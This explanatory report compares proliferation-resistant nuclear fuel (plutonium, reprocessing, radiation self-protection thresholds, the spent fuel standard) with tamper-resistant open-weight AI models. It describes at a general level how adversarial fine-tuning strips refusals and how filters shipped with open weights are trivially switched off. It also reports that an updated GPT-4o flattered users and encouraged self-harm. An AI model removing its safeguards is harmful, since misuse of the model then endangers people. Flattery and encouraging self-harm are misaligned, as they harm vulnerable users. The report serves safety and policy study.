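# Proliferation-resistant nuclear fuel and tamper-resistant AI models compared

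## What is being compared?

Proliferation-resistant nuclear fuel is reactor fuel whose composition or handling makes it harder for a country that has it to build a nuclear weapon. A tamper-resistant AI model keeps its protections against misuse even after someone retrains it. Nuclear engineers have worked on proliferation resistance for decades. AI researchers took up tamper resistance only in the last few years, as developers began to publish powerful models for anyone to download. The two problems are similar enough to compare, though scholars disagree about how much people can learn about AI from nuclear history.

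### How plutonium gets into reactor fuel

Most power reactors run on uranium. The fuel consists of ceramic pellets about a centimetre long, stacked in metal tubes roughly four metres long. The tubes are bundled into fuel assemblies, which weigh between 275 and 685 kg each. According to a National Academies study of spent fuel storage in the United States, 3 to 5 per cent of the uranium in new fuel is uranium-235, the isotope that keeps the chain reaction going, and almost all the rest is uranium-238. Isotopes are forms of one element that differ in the weight of their nuclei but hardly at all in their chemistry. New fuel needs no shielding, and a crane can move it in the open air.

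When a neutron hits a uranium-235 nucleus inside the reactor, the nucleus splits into radioactive fragments called fission products and releases energy and more neutrons. Some of those neutrons hit uranium-238 instead, which usually absorbs them without splitting. The uranium-238 becomes uranium-239, which decays to neptunium-239 and then, within a few days of the capture, to plutonium-239, as the French physics institute IN2P3 explains in *Transforming a fertile nucleus into a fissile nucleus*. Plutonium-239 can itself split and sustain a chain reaction, so some of it is used up in the reactor and adds to the energy output. The rest stays in the fuel. Any reactor with uranium-238 in its fuel makes plutonium this way, whether or not its operators intend to.

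After about five years the fuel is no longer economical to use, and the operator removes it as spent fuel. IN2P3's *Key figures on spent fuel composition* starts with a tonne of new fuel containing 965 kg of uranium-238 and 35 kg of uranium-235, and the uranium-238 is largely unchanged at unloading. The World Nuclear Association, an industry body, puts plutonium at around 1.15 per cent of typical spent fuel, or between 11 and 12 kg per tonne.

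A National Academies study from the mid-1990s calculated that a large reactor discharges about 300 kg of plutonium a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites around the world, defines 8 kg of plutonium as a "significant quantity", roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. One year's spent fuel from such a reactor therefore contains about 37 significant quantities.

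### Why reprocessing is the sensitive point

A weapon-maker cannot use plutonium while it is still in spent fuel. A weapon needs concentrated material, and the plutonium in spent fuel is thinly spread through uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction on its own. The fission products around it are also so radioactive that people have to handle the fuel by remote control, behind shielding. A state that wants the plutonium must first extract it by reprocessing the fuel, a chemical treatment that separates plutonium or uranium from the rest.

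Anyone who holds weapons-grade uranium can blend it with ordinary uranium-238 until it is too dilute for a weapon. Chemistry cannot undo the blending, because the isotopes are chemically almost identical, so a would-be weapon-maker would need an enrichment plant. The National Academies point out in *Spent-Fuel Standard for Disposition of Excess Weapon Plutonium* that no such dilution with another isotope is practical for plutonium. Plutonium can be mixed with uranium, but reprocessing can separate the two again because they are different elements. Plutonium therefore needs other protection, such as the radiation and bulk of the fuel around it.

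Reprocessing shortens the time a state would need to turn plutonium into finished metal parts for a weapon. The IAEA's planning estimates are one to three months for plutonium still inside irradiated fuel, one to three weeks for separated plutonium compounds, and seven to ten days for plutonium metal. These figures understate the difference reprocessing makes, because they assume that the state has already built and tested every facility it needs. They leave out the time and money needed to build a reprocessing plant, which may be the larger part of the obstacle for a country without one.

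Reprocessing also has civilian uses. European plants separate plutonium to make fresh reactor fuel, so owning a plant does not by itself reveal its owner's purpose. The cost of a plant is also a weaker barrier than it once was. The National Academies study counted the expense and difficulty of reprocessing among the significant barriers to more countries acquiring nuclear weapons, but noted that 14 countries were known by then to have plants and that much of the expense came from strict purity and safety standards.

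Civilian spent fuel is also only one possible source of weapons material, and historically a minor one. The US Department of Energy says that most if not all of the states that acquired nuclear weapons made the material in dedicated facilities rather than diverting it from inspected civilian power plants. The department's stated aim for proliferation resistance is therefore only to keep the civilian route less attractive than dedicated facilities.

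### How a language model comes to know dangerous things

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of simple, connected calculating units. Its weights are the numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the next, and together they determine what the model does. A training program sets the weights by repeatedly feeding text through the network, measuring how far the output is from the right answer, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error. Each adjustment is called a step.

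The first stage of training, pretraining, is by far the most expensive. The model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes pretraining runs that take weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

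To predict scientific text well, a model has to learn a good deal of science. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, and that developers find this knowledge hard to remove or substantially change afterwards. The knowledge is spread across the weights, so developers can't find and delete a single part that contains it. Unless someone filters the training text beforehand, the model learns whatever is there, including virology that both a vaccine researcher and a terrorist might want.

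How dangerous this is in practice remains uncertain. In 2025, several developers released new models with additional protections because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that it is still difficult to tell how much material obstacles, such as the difficulty of obtaining what a weapon requires, hold novices back.

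Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives, whether the subject is a pathogen or bread. Turning it into an assistant takes further training on much less data. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on examples of the behaviour they want. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they reward the outputs that people prefer and penalise the others. Developers can use either method to teach a model to refuse, by including harmful requests in the training and reinforcing answers that decline them. Most of the knowledge from pretraining is still in the weights afterwards, but the model responds differently when someone asks for it.

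Refusal is the most familiar protection, but others target the knowledge itself. Developers can try to remove knowledge from a model through further training (unlearning), or they can remove a dangerous subject from the training text before pretraining (data filtering).

Customers also use fine-tuning to adapt a model to their own purposes, and it can be very cheap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples, all generated by stronger models. The same kind of training that teaches a model to refuse requests can also remove those refusals, and fine-tuning for that purpose is called adversarial.

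### What releasing the weights means

A company that has trained a model can keep the weights on its own computers and let people use the model through a website or a programming interface. This is called a closed model. If the company instead publishes the weights, so that anyone can download, run and change the model, it is called an open-weight model. People often loosely call these models "open source", though many developers who publish weights withhold the training data and code. Open-weight models have uses that closed ones serve less well or not at all. A hospital can run one without sending patient records to an outside company, researchers can examine its internals for flaws, and a small firm can adapt one to a language that the large developers neglect.

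Publishing a model's weights is permanent, unlike an ordinary product release. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. If testers had found something equally bad in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and asked people to switch, but the copies people had already downloaded would have stayed as they were.

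Websites that host models can take one down, which puts it out of reach of many casual users but doesn't affect existing copies. The NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, likewise says that developers who publish a model's weights cannot withdraw access to them and can no longer control or see what users do with them.

### The comparison

In both fields, someone shares something useful that contains something dangerous. The recipient has to carry out a further operation to access the dangerous part, and the designer tries to make that operation harder.

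In the nuclear case, the useful thing is reactor fuel and its associated technology, the dangerous content is plutonium, and the operation that separates it out is reprocessing. In the AI case, the useful thing is a model with published weights, the dangerous content is harmful knowledge the model may contain, and the corresponding operation is adversarial fine-tuning. If the model has the knowledge but refuses to share it, fine-tuning only has to remove the refusal. If the developer filtered the knowledge out beforehand, there may be little to release, and whoever does the fine-tuning has to supply what is missing. Refusal and filtering are both model safeguards, and tamper resistance is the degree to which either survives changes to the model's weights or internal activity.

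Both technologies aim to make misuse harder, not impossible. The National Academies note in *Glossary and Acronyms* that people often misread "proliferation resistant" as "proliferation proof". Casper and colleagues write that anyone can undo any AI model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data, so developers can only hope to make the work onerous. A fair test of either technology therefore measures how much extra time, money, skill and equipment misuse requires, and for whom.

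The two fields try to stop different actors. The agreed international definition of proliferation resistance is the degree to which a nuclear energy system impedes a state from diverting material or misusing technology to obtain nuclear weapons. The National Academies' *Proliferation Risk in Nuclear Fuel Cycles* (2011) notes that this definition leaves out terrorists and other non-state groups. Tamper resistance is not limited to one type of actor. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes the defining challenge of open-weight safety as the ability of anyone downstream to modify the model however they like.

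### Barriers inside and barriers around

Nuclear specialists divide barriers to misuse into intrinsic and extrinsic ones, and the division applies fairly well to AI. An intrinsic barrier is part of the material or the model itself. Examples are the radiation from spent fuel, which goes wherever the fuel goes, and a model's training to refuse harmful requests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, describes defences of this kind as hard to separate from the model.

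An extrinsic barrier is something people place around the material or the model. Guards and inspectors at a storage site are extrinsic. So is a filter a company runs on its own servers to block dangerous questions before they reach a closed model.

Nuclear policy combines the two kinds of barrier. The IAEA uses its estimates of conversion time to decide how quickly its inspectors must be able to detect missing material. Plutonium in irradiated fuel would take months to convert and separated plutonium only weeks, so the intrinsic barrier gives inspectors, who are part of the extrinsic one, more time to detect a loss. The IAEA's *INPRO Collaborative Project* (2012), part of a programme for assessing new nuclear energy systems, makes the combination a basic principle and calls for several barriers of each kind throughout a system's life. The National Academies' spent fuel standard, under which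 surplus weapons plutonium should end up about as hard to recover and use as the plutonium in civilian spent fuel, relies on intrinsic barriers in particular.

Closed AI models also have both kinds. The company can check who its customers are, watch for misuse and block accounts, and the model's own training provides further protection. Publishing the weights removes most of the protections outside the model. A developer can ship a filter with an open-weight model, but Casper and colleagues describe switching it off as trivial for anyone who has the model. The remaining protection is mainly in the weights, so researchers have put a lot of effort into making it last, but modest fine-tuning has undone most of the model safeguards tested so far.

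The two fields use the word "safeguards" for nearly opposite things. In the nuclear field, safeguards are the accounting, surveillance and inspection that the IAEA uses to verify that states are keeping their agreements. They aim to deter states through the risk of early detection and do not make plutonium any harder to separate, so they are an extrinsic barrier. In AI, the word can cover any protective measure, including filters, but the safeguards that matter for open weights are trained into the model, which makes them an intrinsic barrier. If someone removes them on a private computer, the developer will not normally find out.

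## How does radiation protect spent fuel, and for how long?

Radiation makes spent fuel dangerous to approach, so the plutonium inside it is hard to steal. Regulators call this self-protection and set the threshold at about 100 rem per hour at one metre. Fuel that has just left a power reactor is far above that level, but its radioactivity declines every year, and a country without a permanent disposal site may have to store the fuel for longer than the protection lasts.

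### What produces the radiation

Most fission products are unstable. When their nuclei decay, they often emit gamma rays, which are like X-rays but usually carry more energy. Gamma rays pass easily through the fuel's metal tubes and the surrounding air. The half-life of an isotope is the time it takes for half of its nuclei to decay. Isotopes with short half-lives are intensely radioactive, but only for a short time.

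A newly unloaded assembly contains hundreds of isotopes, and the mix changes as the fuel cools. Caesium-134, with a half-life of about two years, is an important source of gamma rays in the first decade and has almost vanished after 20 years. Caesium-137 lasts much longer, with a half-life of about 30 years. *Used Fuel Storage Security* (Durán, Garrett and Garrett, 2010) names caesium-137 and strontium-90 as the main sources of radiation after about 50 years. According to the accompanying slides, the radiation declines at the rate of caesium-137 after 20 to 30 years, which makes the later decline easy to predict.

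The rem is a unit of radiation dose that accounts for how much the radiation harms the body. Most people receive a fraction of a rem a year from natural sources. For gamma rays, one rem is practically equal to one rad, the unit used in some of the rules, and 100 rad equal one gray.

*Dose rate estimates from irradiated light-water-reactor fuel assemblies in air* (Lloyd, Sheaffer and Sutcliffe, 1994) gives calculated dose rates near typical unshielded fuel assemblies from pressurised-water and boiling-water reactors, the two common types of power reactor. Even after 15 years of cooling, a person one metre from the middle of an assembly would receive 450 rem within several minutes, a dose that kills about half of the people who receive it. The dose rate falls steeply in the first ten years as the short-lived isotopes decay, and by year 15 it is about a tenth of what it was one year after the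 fuel left the reactor.

The dose rate also falls with distance. Lloyd and colleagues found that at five metres it is less than a tenth of the rate at one metre, and at ten metres about a fiftieth. Over the same distances, radiation from a very small source would weaken by factors of 25 and 100, because it spreads over an area that grows with the square of the distance. Radiation weakens more slowly close to an assembly because the assembly is roughly four metres long, so the radiation comes from a line rather than a point.

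### Where the threshold came from

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear sites in the United States, has used the figure of 100 rem per hour for more than half a century. In April 1979 its commissioners asked their staff what the figure was based on. Harold Denton, in *Report on the Self-Protection Criterion*, traced it to the first US rule on the physical protection of nuclear material, published in April 1969. Staff members told him that the radiation level was meant to deter a thief, not to disable one. They had mainly been thinking of a single, rather unsophisticated thief.

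The US Department of Energy, which has its own security rules, arrived at the same number by a different argument, which Durán and colleagues found in a 1995 departmental guide. Specialists at the time estimated that a dose somewhere between 250 and 450 rem would kill half of those exposed. The department took the midpoint, 350 rem, calculated that about 117 rem per hour would deliver it in three hours, and rounded that rate to 100. At the rounded rate, the dose takes three and a half hours to accumulate, and a person who receives it may not die for weeks. Material at the threshold is therefore dangerous to someone who stays near it for several hours, but that doesn't mean it would stop a theft in progress.

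### What the threshold changes

Material above the threshold needs less protection against theft. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Exemptions for certain quantities and kinds of special nuclear material* exempts material from a list of security requirements if it is not readily separable from other radioactive material and, without shielding, gives off more than 1 gray (100 rad) per hour at one metre from any accessible surface. Older versions of the rule set the distance at three feet (0.91 metres).

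The threshold also affects how the NRC classifies material. Horowitz (2025), in *Regulatory Considerations for Domestic Reprocessing Facility Physical Security*, sets out the commission's three categories, which depend mainly on the type and quantity of material. Two kilograms or more of unirradiated plutonium is in Category I, which has much stricter requirements than the others, for example on armed response and who may enter. Fuel that was in Category I or II before entering a reactor may drop one category while its radiation exceeds the threshold. Once the radiation falls to the threshold or below, the material counts as unirradiated again.

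Spent fuel contains 11 to 12 kg of plutonium per tonne, so less than 200 kg of it contains 2 kg of plutonium, and a single large assembly holds at least that much. Durán and colleagues warn that old stored fuel could become a Category I quantity once regulators stop counting its radiation as protection, even though its plutonium has hardly changed.

For now, the NRC does not regard commercial spent fuel as an attractive target for thieves, partly because it is large, hot and radioactive. Security at storage sites is mainly meant to prevent sabotage, meaning an attack that would release radioactive material.

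### How long the protection lasts

After the first few decades, the radiation declines as caesium-137 decays, with a half-life of 30 years. The fraction of caesium-137 left after *t* years is (1/2)^(*t*/30), so half is left after 30 years, a quarter after 60 and an eighth after 90.

Suppose an assembly gives off 1,000 rem per hour at one metre after 30 years of cooling. This is a round number within the range that estimates for pressurised-water reactor fuel imply. If the decay of caesium-137 determines how fast the dose rate falls after that, the dose rates are as follows.

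| Years since the fuel left the reactor | Share of the year-30 radiation left | Dose rate at one metre (rem per hour) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 100% | 1,000 |
| 60 | 50% | 500 |
| 90 | 25% | 250 |
| 120 | 12.5% | 125 |
| 130 | 10% | 100 |
| 300 | 0.2% | 2 |

The assembly reaches the threshold after about 130 years. This estimate is not very sensitive to the starting figure, because an assembly twice as radioactive would take only one more half-life, or 30 years, to reach the threshold.

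Durán and colleagues did this calculation for real fuel by extending Lloyd and colleagues' estimates, which stopped at 50 years. Fuel from boiling-water reactors fell below the threshold after about 100 years, and fuel from pressurised-water reactors after 120 to 150. Fuel with a higher burn-up, meaning it had produced more energy per tonne, took longer because it contained more fission products.

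They then recalculated the dose rates with more recent software and updated factors for converting radiation into dose, and got values about half as high. The new factors explained most of the difference, but the rest was not yet accounted for. In the slides, they estimated that spent fuel would lose its self-protection after about 70 years. The results were preliminary, and their graph covered fuel with low burn-up, so 70 years is better read as an early date for older fuel than as a forecast for all spent fuel. On that estimate, fuel that left a reactor in 1975 would lose its self-protection around 2045, or around 2075 if 100 years is right.

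The United States may have to store its spent fuel well past either date. The government dropped its plan to bury the fuel under Yucca Mountain in Nevada, and the fuel has stayed in pools and dry casks, mostly at the power plants. When Durán and colleagues wrote, the NRC licensed storage sites for 20 years at a time and had extended some licences to a total of 60 years, but in its guidance it suggested planning for up to 300 years of storage.

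By then the assembly in the table would give off about 2 rem per hour, a fiftieth of the threshold. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so more than 99 per cent of it would remain. Durán and colleagues concluded that security planners should not count on any self-protection in storage on this timescale, and that sites may have to guard against theft as well as sabotage. Guards, stronger barriers or other measures outside the fuel would have to make up for the lost radiation.

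### Would the threshold stop a determined thief?

Critics have long argued that 100 rem per hour is too low even before the fuel has aged. Denton pointed out that by 1979 security planners expected a determined, violent and properly equipped group rather than a lone amateur. The group's members would share the dose and might not care about it. Denton concluded that the figure was "no longer an appropriate self-protection criterion".

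Much of the disagreement stems from the difference between a lethal dose and a disabling one. Somebody who receives 450 rem may well die, but usually weeks later, and can keep functioning in the meantime. In 2005, Coates and colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory studied how much radiation it takes to stop a person from finishing a task. Horowitz reports their conclusion that 10,000 rad per hour, 100 times the threshold, would incapacitate someone in about 30 minutes. Durán and colleagues estimate that commercial fuel falls below 10,000 rad per hour within its first ten years. For spent fuel from research reactors, the small reactors that universities and laboratories use for experiments, the Oak Ridge team found that the current threshold gives no protection against a committed terrorist.

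Lloyd and colleagues had already questioned the common belief that spent fuel is safe from theft because only specialised facilities can handle it. They thought a small group working in secret could obtain plutonium from fuel that had cooled for several years, if its members were willing to accept substantial but not lethal radiation doses.

The University of Virginia (1978) raised a different objection in a letter to the NRC about research-reactor fuel. The threshold is the same for every piece of fuel, regardless of how much weapons-usable material the piece contains. Someone who wanted 5 kg of that material would need many small fuel elements but only a few large ones, so their dose would depend on the size of the elements. The university proposed scaling the threshold to the mass of weapons-usable material. It started from a dose of 1,000 rem, which makes a person severely ill within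 hours, and assumed the person received it during half an hour of exposure to 5 kg. This gives 2,000 rem per hour for 5 kg, or 0.4 rem per hour per gram.

Under the proposal, a fuel element with 250 g of material would still need 100 rem per hour. The university's elements contained 162 or 192 g and would have needed only 65 or 77 rem per hour, so the university stood to gain. But the heaviest element on its list, at 775 g, would have needed 310. Although the letter did not discuss power reactors, under the same formula an assembly with 5 kg of plutonium would need 2,000 rem per hour, twice what the assembly in the table gives off after 30 years.

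The letter also noted that more radioactive fuel exposes a reactor's own staff to more radiation and makes sabotage more harmful. A rule that rewards radioactivity as self-protection can therefore make a site less safe in other ways.

### The case for keeping it

Denton did not think his criticism applied to power-reactor fuel. He judged that even a determined terrorist group would lack the equipment to take it without being seriously incapacitated. Lloyd and colleagues were less confident, but by their own figures, the dose rate near power-reactor fuel during the first decades is many times higher than the rule requires, so the choice of threshold makes little practical difference in that period. A thief would also have to reprocess the fuel.

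The threshold matters more for research reactors. Denton reported that their spent fuel generally gave off less than 200 rem per hour and frequently less than 100. Unlike power reactors, many research reactors ran on highly enriched uranium, which is a weapons concern before any plutonium forms. Pond and Matos (1996), in *Photon Dose Rates from Spent Fuel Assemblies with Relation to Self-Protection*, showed that how long such fuel stays above the threshold depends on how much of it the reactor has burned and how intensively.

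Tightening the rule would have been expensive for these reactors. Denton counted 23 that were permitted to hold enough material to fall under stricter requirements then in preparation, and he expected the cost to force many of them to close. Some might have kept running only to keep their fuel radioactive enough for the exemption. These consequences are a good argument against a sudden change, but they do not show that the fuel was protected.

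A fixed number is useful because an operator can measure or calculate whether the fuel meets it. The Department of Energy has since adopted a more flexible test, which Horowitz describes. A site can treat radiation as self-protection if it lists the tasks a thief would have to complete, estimates how long they would take, and shows that the radiation would incapacitate the thief before the tasks were finished. This is the right thing to test, but the result depends on assumptions about the thief that nobody can check in advance.

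### The rules today

The NRC's staff eventually reached much the same conclusion as Denton. In a 2015 document preparing for a new rule, they found that the existing dose-rate threshold would probably not be sufficient, because thieves might finish before the radiation incapacitated them. According to Horowitz, they proposed raising it to 5,000 rad per hour. The assembly in the table would fall below that level well before its thirtieth year, so much of the fuel now in storage would no longer count as self-protecting.

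The commission never adopted the proposal. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Supplement to Fuel Cycle Program Integrated Schedule* (2023), the commissioners suspended the work in 2016 and revived it in 2018 with a much narrower scope. In 2019 the staff recommended dropping it, but in 2021 the commissioners rejected that recommendation and asked for a full range of options. *Enhanced Security for Special Nuclear Material* (Reed, 2022) listed a higher threshold among those options, and it was still under consideration in November 2023. In October 2025 the threshold in the exemption was still 1 gray per hour.

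The staff had meanwhile become less convinced that storage sites needed new security rules. Dorman (2022), in *Rulemaking Options for Revising Security Requirements for Facilities Storing Spent Nuclear Fuel*, recommended ending a separate effort begun in 2007. He argued that existing requirements, together with orders the NRC issued after the attacks of 11 September 2001, gave adequate protection. He concentrated on sabotage of fuel in storage, so his assessment does not cover what should happen when the fuel stops being self-protecting.

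Since then, US policy has moved towards lighter regulation. In February 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) dropped three other planned rules on the security of spent fuel and a future repository, as Nuclear News reported in *NRC ends work on three proposed rules for securing spent fuel* (2026). One reason was a May 2025 presidential order to reform the agency. The NRC's June proposal, *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), would let more storage sites that are separate from an operating reactor use security rules written for storage alone. Sites that chose this option would no longer have to defend against the standard attack scenario that the NRC sets for power reactors. The NRC argues that the risk at these sites is lower because they have no fuelled reactor and keep all their fuel in robust casks.

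## What is the spent fuel standard?

The spent fuel standard is a benchmark for disposing of plutonium left over from nuclear weapons. A disposal method meets it by making that plutonium about as hard to obtain and use as the plutonium in ordinary spent fuel. The need arose at the end of the Cold War, when the United States and Russia were dismantling large numbers of warheads. Their plutonium was already separated, so a thief would not need a reprocessing plant, and either government could put it back into weapons if relations worsened.

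The United States had made roughly 100 tons of plutonium for weapons by 1989, according to The Steady State's *Plutonium Giveaway Another Rash Step*, a commentary critical of current policy. It has since declared more than 60 tonnes of weapons-grade plutonium surplus, according to the National Academies' *Review of the Department of Energy's Plans for Disposal of Surplus Plutonium* (2020).

A committee of the National Academy of Sciences proposed the spent fuel standard in 1994. It requires plutonium to be, in the committee's words, "roughly as difficult to acquire, process, and use in nuclear weapons" as the plutonium in commercial spent fuel. In 1995 the committee added that the standard does not prescribe any particular mix of radiation, dilution and isotopes for achieving this. Spent fuel becomes easier to handle as it ages, so the committee based the comparison on fuel 20 to 30 years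 out of the reactor, which it expected to be about average for the period from 2000 to 2030.

People soon disagreed about how to interpret "roughly". In 1998 the US Department of Energy asked the Academy to convene a panel to clarify the standard and judge whether the department's two preferred disposal methods met it. The National Academies' *Charge to the Panel* shows that the department did not ask how secure the plutonium would be on the way to its final form. The panel reported in 2000, and the National Academies' *Clarifying the Spent-Fuel Standard* gives the fullest account of its reasoning.

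### Why only intrinsic barriers count

To distinguish the material from whatever surrounds it, the panel looked for the smallest item containing plutonium that someone could take away without the kind of cutting or processing that only the host state (the country that holds the plutonium) could realistically manage. For ordinary spent fuel, that item is the fuel assembly. The cask around the assembly does not count, because it would not delay attackers for long. Vaults, fences, alarms and guards do not count either.

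The panel defended this rule by arguing that the alternative would be absurd. If a strong enough vault with good enough alarms and guards could meet the standard whatever was inside, then bars of pure plutonium would meet it, and so would intact pits, the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons. But the United States would never have accepted pits in a Russian vault as a lasting solution, and other countries would not have seen such storage in either country as a sign of good intentions.

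Guards and alarms can also fail, and the panel trusted them less in Russia than in the United States. Most importantly, they do little to stop the state that controls them from using the plutonium in weapons again. A government gives other countries better evidence that it will not rebuild its arsenal if it turns its plutonium into something radioactive and hard to process than if it only locks the plutonium away.

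### A floor and a ceiling

The panel considered the standard necessary, because surplus plutonium that fell short of it would add to the risks spent fuel already poses. But it did not consider the standard sufficient. Spent fuel is not adequately self-protecting, so plutonium that is only as well protected still needs guards and monitoring. The panel wanted countries to strengthen these extrinsic barriers over time, as the radiation fades and reprocessing technology spreads, and eventually to put the material in a monitored underground repository.

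The standard is also a ceiling, because the panel saw little benefit in making weapons plutonium much harder to recover than the plutonium in spent fuel. The 1995 report expected the world's civilian spent fuel to contain more than 1,000 tonnes of plutonium in the first decades of this century. The United States and Russia later agreed to dispose of at least 34 tonnes each. Together that is 68 tonnes, or less than 7 per cent of the civilian amount. Anyone able to extract plutonium from spent fuel could still seek it in the civilian stock, much as someone denied one open-weight AI model can turn to an equally capable one that is already public. Meeting a stricter standard would also take time, and the weapons plutonium would meanwhile remain in a more dangerous form.

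The panel's argument for a ceiling holds only if society is unwilling to give all civilian plutonium the same extra protection as weapons plutonium. The argument is also more convincing when applied to thieves than to the two governments. Thieves might settle for whichever material is easier to get, but a state rebuilding its arsenal would prefer weapons-grade plutonium, because its existing warheads were designed for it, even if plutonium in spent fuel were abundant.

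A disposal method that meets the standard is not necessarily a good one. A more resistant final form usually takes more handling and processing, and each extra step gives thieves another opportunity to steal the material. The panel therefore wanted decision-makers to weigh the added resistance of the final form against the risk of theft during handling and processing, and to consider cost, speed, safety and political acceptability.

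### Three threats and eleven barriers

To apply the standard, the panel listed the intrinsic barriers a plutonium form can have and rated how much each one matters against three threats.

- **Recovery by the host state.** The country that holds the plutonium takes it back for its own arsenal. It would probably want hundreds or thousands of kilograms.
- **Theft for another state.** Thieves, possibly including insiders, take the material for a country that wants nuclear weapons. Tens of kilograms would be useful, or perhaps one or two hundred.
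- **Theft for a subnational group.** A group such as a terrorist organisation steals the material for itself or for a similar group. Enough for one bomb would do.

The barriers follow the order of the steps someone would take: acquiring the material, separating the plutonium from it, and using the plutonium in a weapon.

| Stage | Barrier | Recovery by the host state | Theft for another state | Theft for a subnational group |
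|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | Mass and bulk of each item | Zero to low | Moderate | Moderate |
| Acquisition | Low concentration of plutonium | Zero to low | High | High |
| Acquisition | Radiation hazard to those taking it | Low | Moderate | Moderate |
| Acquisition | Difficulty of partly separating the plutonium on site | Zero to low | High | High |
| Acquisition | Heat, radiation and chemical traces that aid detection | Zero to moderate | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
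| Separation | Difficulty of taking the item apart | Low | Low to moderate | Moderate |
| Separation | Difficulty of the chemical processing | Low | Moderate to high | High |
| Separation | Quantity of material to process | Low to moderate | Moderate to high | High |
| Separation | Hazards to the people processing it | Low | Moderate | Moderate |
| Separation | Traces that aid detection | Zero to moderate | Moderate to high | High |
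| Use | Isotopes that differ from weapons-grade plutonium | Moderate | Moderate | Low |

Most of the barriers rate low against the host state because it can move its own material freely and already has shielding, remote-handling equipment and experienced staff. Several ratings are higher if the state wants to act in secret, since other countries are more likely to notice a large operation or one that releases detectable traces. If the state acts openly, detection no longer matters and some of the ratings fall to zero.

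Thieves have little time and must hide what they are doing. If the plutonium is very dilute, they have to take more material, which requires more people and equipment and makes discovery more likely. Leaving most of the bulk and radioactivity behind would help them greatly, so the panel gave a high rating to the difficulty of doing that on site. Processing the stolen material would also be harder for a small group than for a state.

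The panel rated radiation as only a moderate barrier, even against thieves, so it gave radiation less weight than dilution or the difficulty of chemical processing. The dose would not incapacitate thieves at once, and some would accept it. Critics of the threshold of 100 rem per hour gave much the same reasons.

The mix of isotopes is the only barrier that matters less against a subnational group than against a state. Weapons-grade plutonium is about 94 per cent plutonium-239, compared with about 60 per cent for the plutonium in typical spent fuel. A state that used plutonium from spent fuel would probably have to modify its weapons and test them again. A terrorist group would be less concerned about reliable performance. The panel stressed that the lower share of plutonium-239 makes weapons harder to build but does not rule them out.

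The panel gave the three threats equal weight because it expected their relative importance to change. It thought none of them was likely to occur while easier sources existed, such as the separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium in military and civilian stores. But it recommended starting disposal promptly because the work would take decades.

### Why there is no formula

The panel considered a formula that would convert the ratings for each barrier into points and set a pass mark, but concluded that it would be very difficult to construct and might not be desirable. The importance of a barrier depends on the threat, and a strength in one barrier may offset a weakness in another. Spent fuel also varies widely in type, age and time spent in the reactor. When a form falls short in some respect, fixing it may cause delays that do more harm than the shortfall.

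The panel preferred the judgement of experienced people, guided by a systematic comparison. It rated each disposal form on each barrier as better than typical spent fuel, comparable, worse or much worse, and then considered how important the differences were. This resembles a scoring system without fixed weights. The disadvantage is that two careful panels could reach different verdicts on a borderline case, because no instrument can measure whether a form is "roughly" as resistant as spent fuel.

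### Verdicts on the two methods

One of the department's methods was to make the plutonium into mixed-oxide (MOX) fuel, a mixture of plutonium oxide and uranium oxide, and use it in a power reactor. The reactor would consume some of the plutonium, change the mix of isotopes in the rest and leave fission products in the fuel. The other method, can-in-canister immobilisation, would seal the plutonium inside a large block of radioactive glass without using it in a reactor.

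The National Academies' *Evaluating Pu Disposition Forms Against the Standard* compared new plutonium disposition forms, as they would be at ten years old, with 30-year-old spent fuel from light-water reactors, which include pressurised-water and boiling-water reactors. It also considered MOX fuel from CANDU reactors, a Canadian design with much smaller fuel assemblies.

| Form | Mass of one item | Plutonium content | Dose rate at one metre (rem per hour) | Verdict |
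|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical spent fuel | 250–670 kg | About 1% | 500–800 | Benchmark |
| MOX from light-water reactors | 250–670 kg | 2–3% | 1,000–1,500 | Meets the standard |
| MOX from CANDU reactors, standard | 24 kg | About 1.4% | About 50 | Does not meet it |
| MOX from CANDU reactors, in welded racks | About 1,000 kg | About 1.8% | About 700 | Marginal |
| Can-in-canister | About 2,500 kg | About 1% | About 500 | Depends on further work |

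MOX from light-water reactors met the standard even though it contained two to three times as much plutonium per kilogram as typical spent fuel. Its stronger radiation and heat partly made up for this by making a theft easier to detect, as did its higher concentration of plutonium, which would expose anyone processing it to a greater risk of an accidental chain reaction. The panel judged the remaining difference small enough to count the two fuels as "roughly" equal.

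Standard CANDU fuel was worse than the benchmark on four barriers and better on none. Its assemblies were about half a metre long and gave off about a tenth as much radiation as typical spent fuel. The panel also looked at a Canadian proposal, CANFLEX, to keep the fuel in the reactor for longer and lock 40 assemblies into a welded rack. The loaded rack would have been much heavier and more radioactive than a single standard assembly, but the panel worried that thieves might find it worth breaking up, and called the decision close.

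The can-in-canister design was the hardest to judge. An earlier design, approved in the 1995 report, mixed plutonium directly into the radioactive glass. The department found that this would be technically difficult and could delay its existing programme for turning military waste into glass, so it decided to put the plutonium into ceramic discs that contained no fission products. Each disc was a little smaller than a hockey puck. Workers would stack 560 of them in steel cans inside a canister three metres long and pour the radioactive glass around the cans. Each canister would hold about 29 kg of plutonium.

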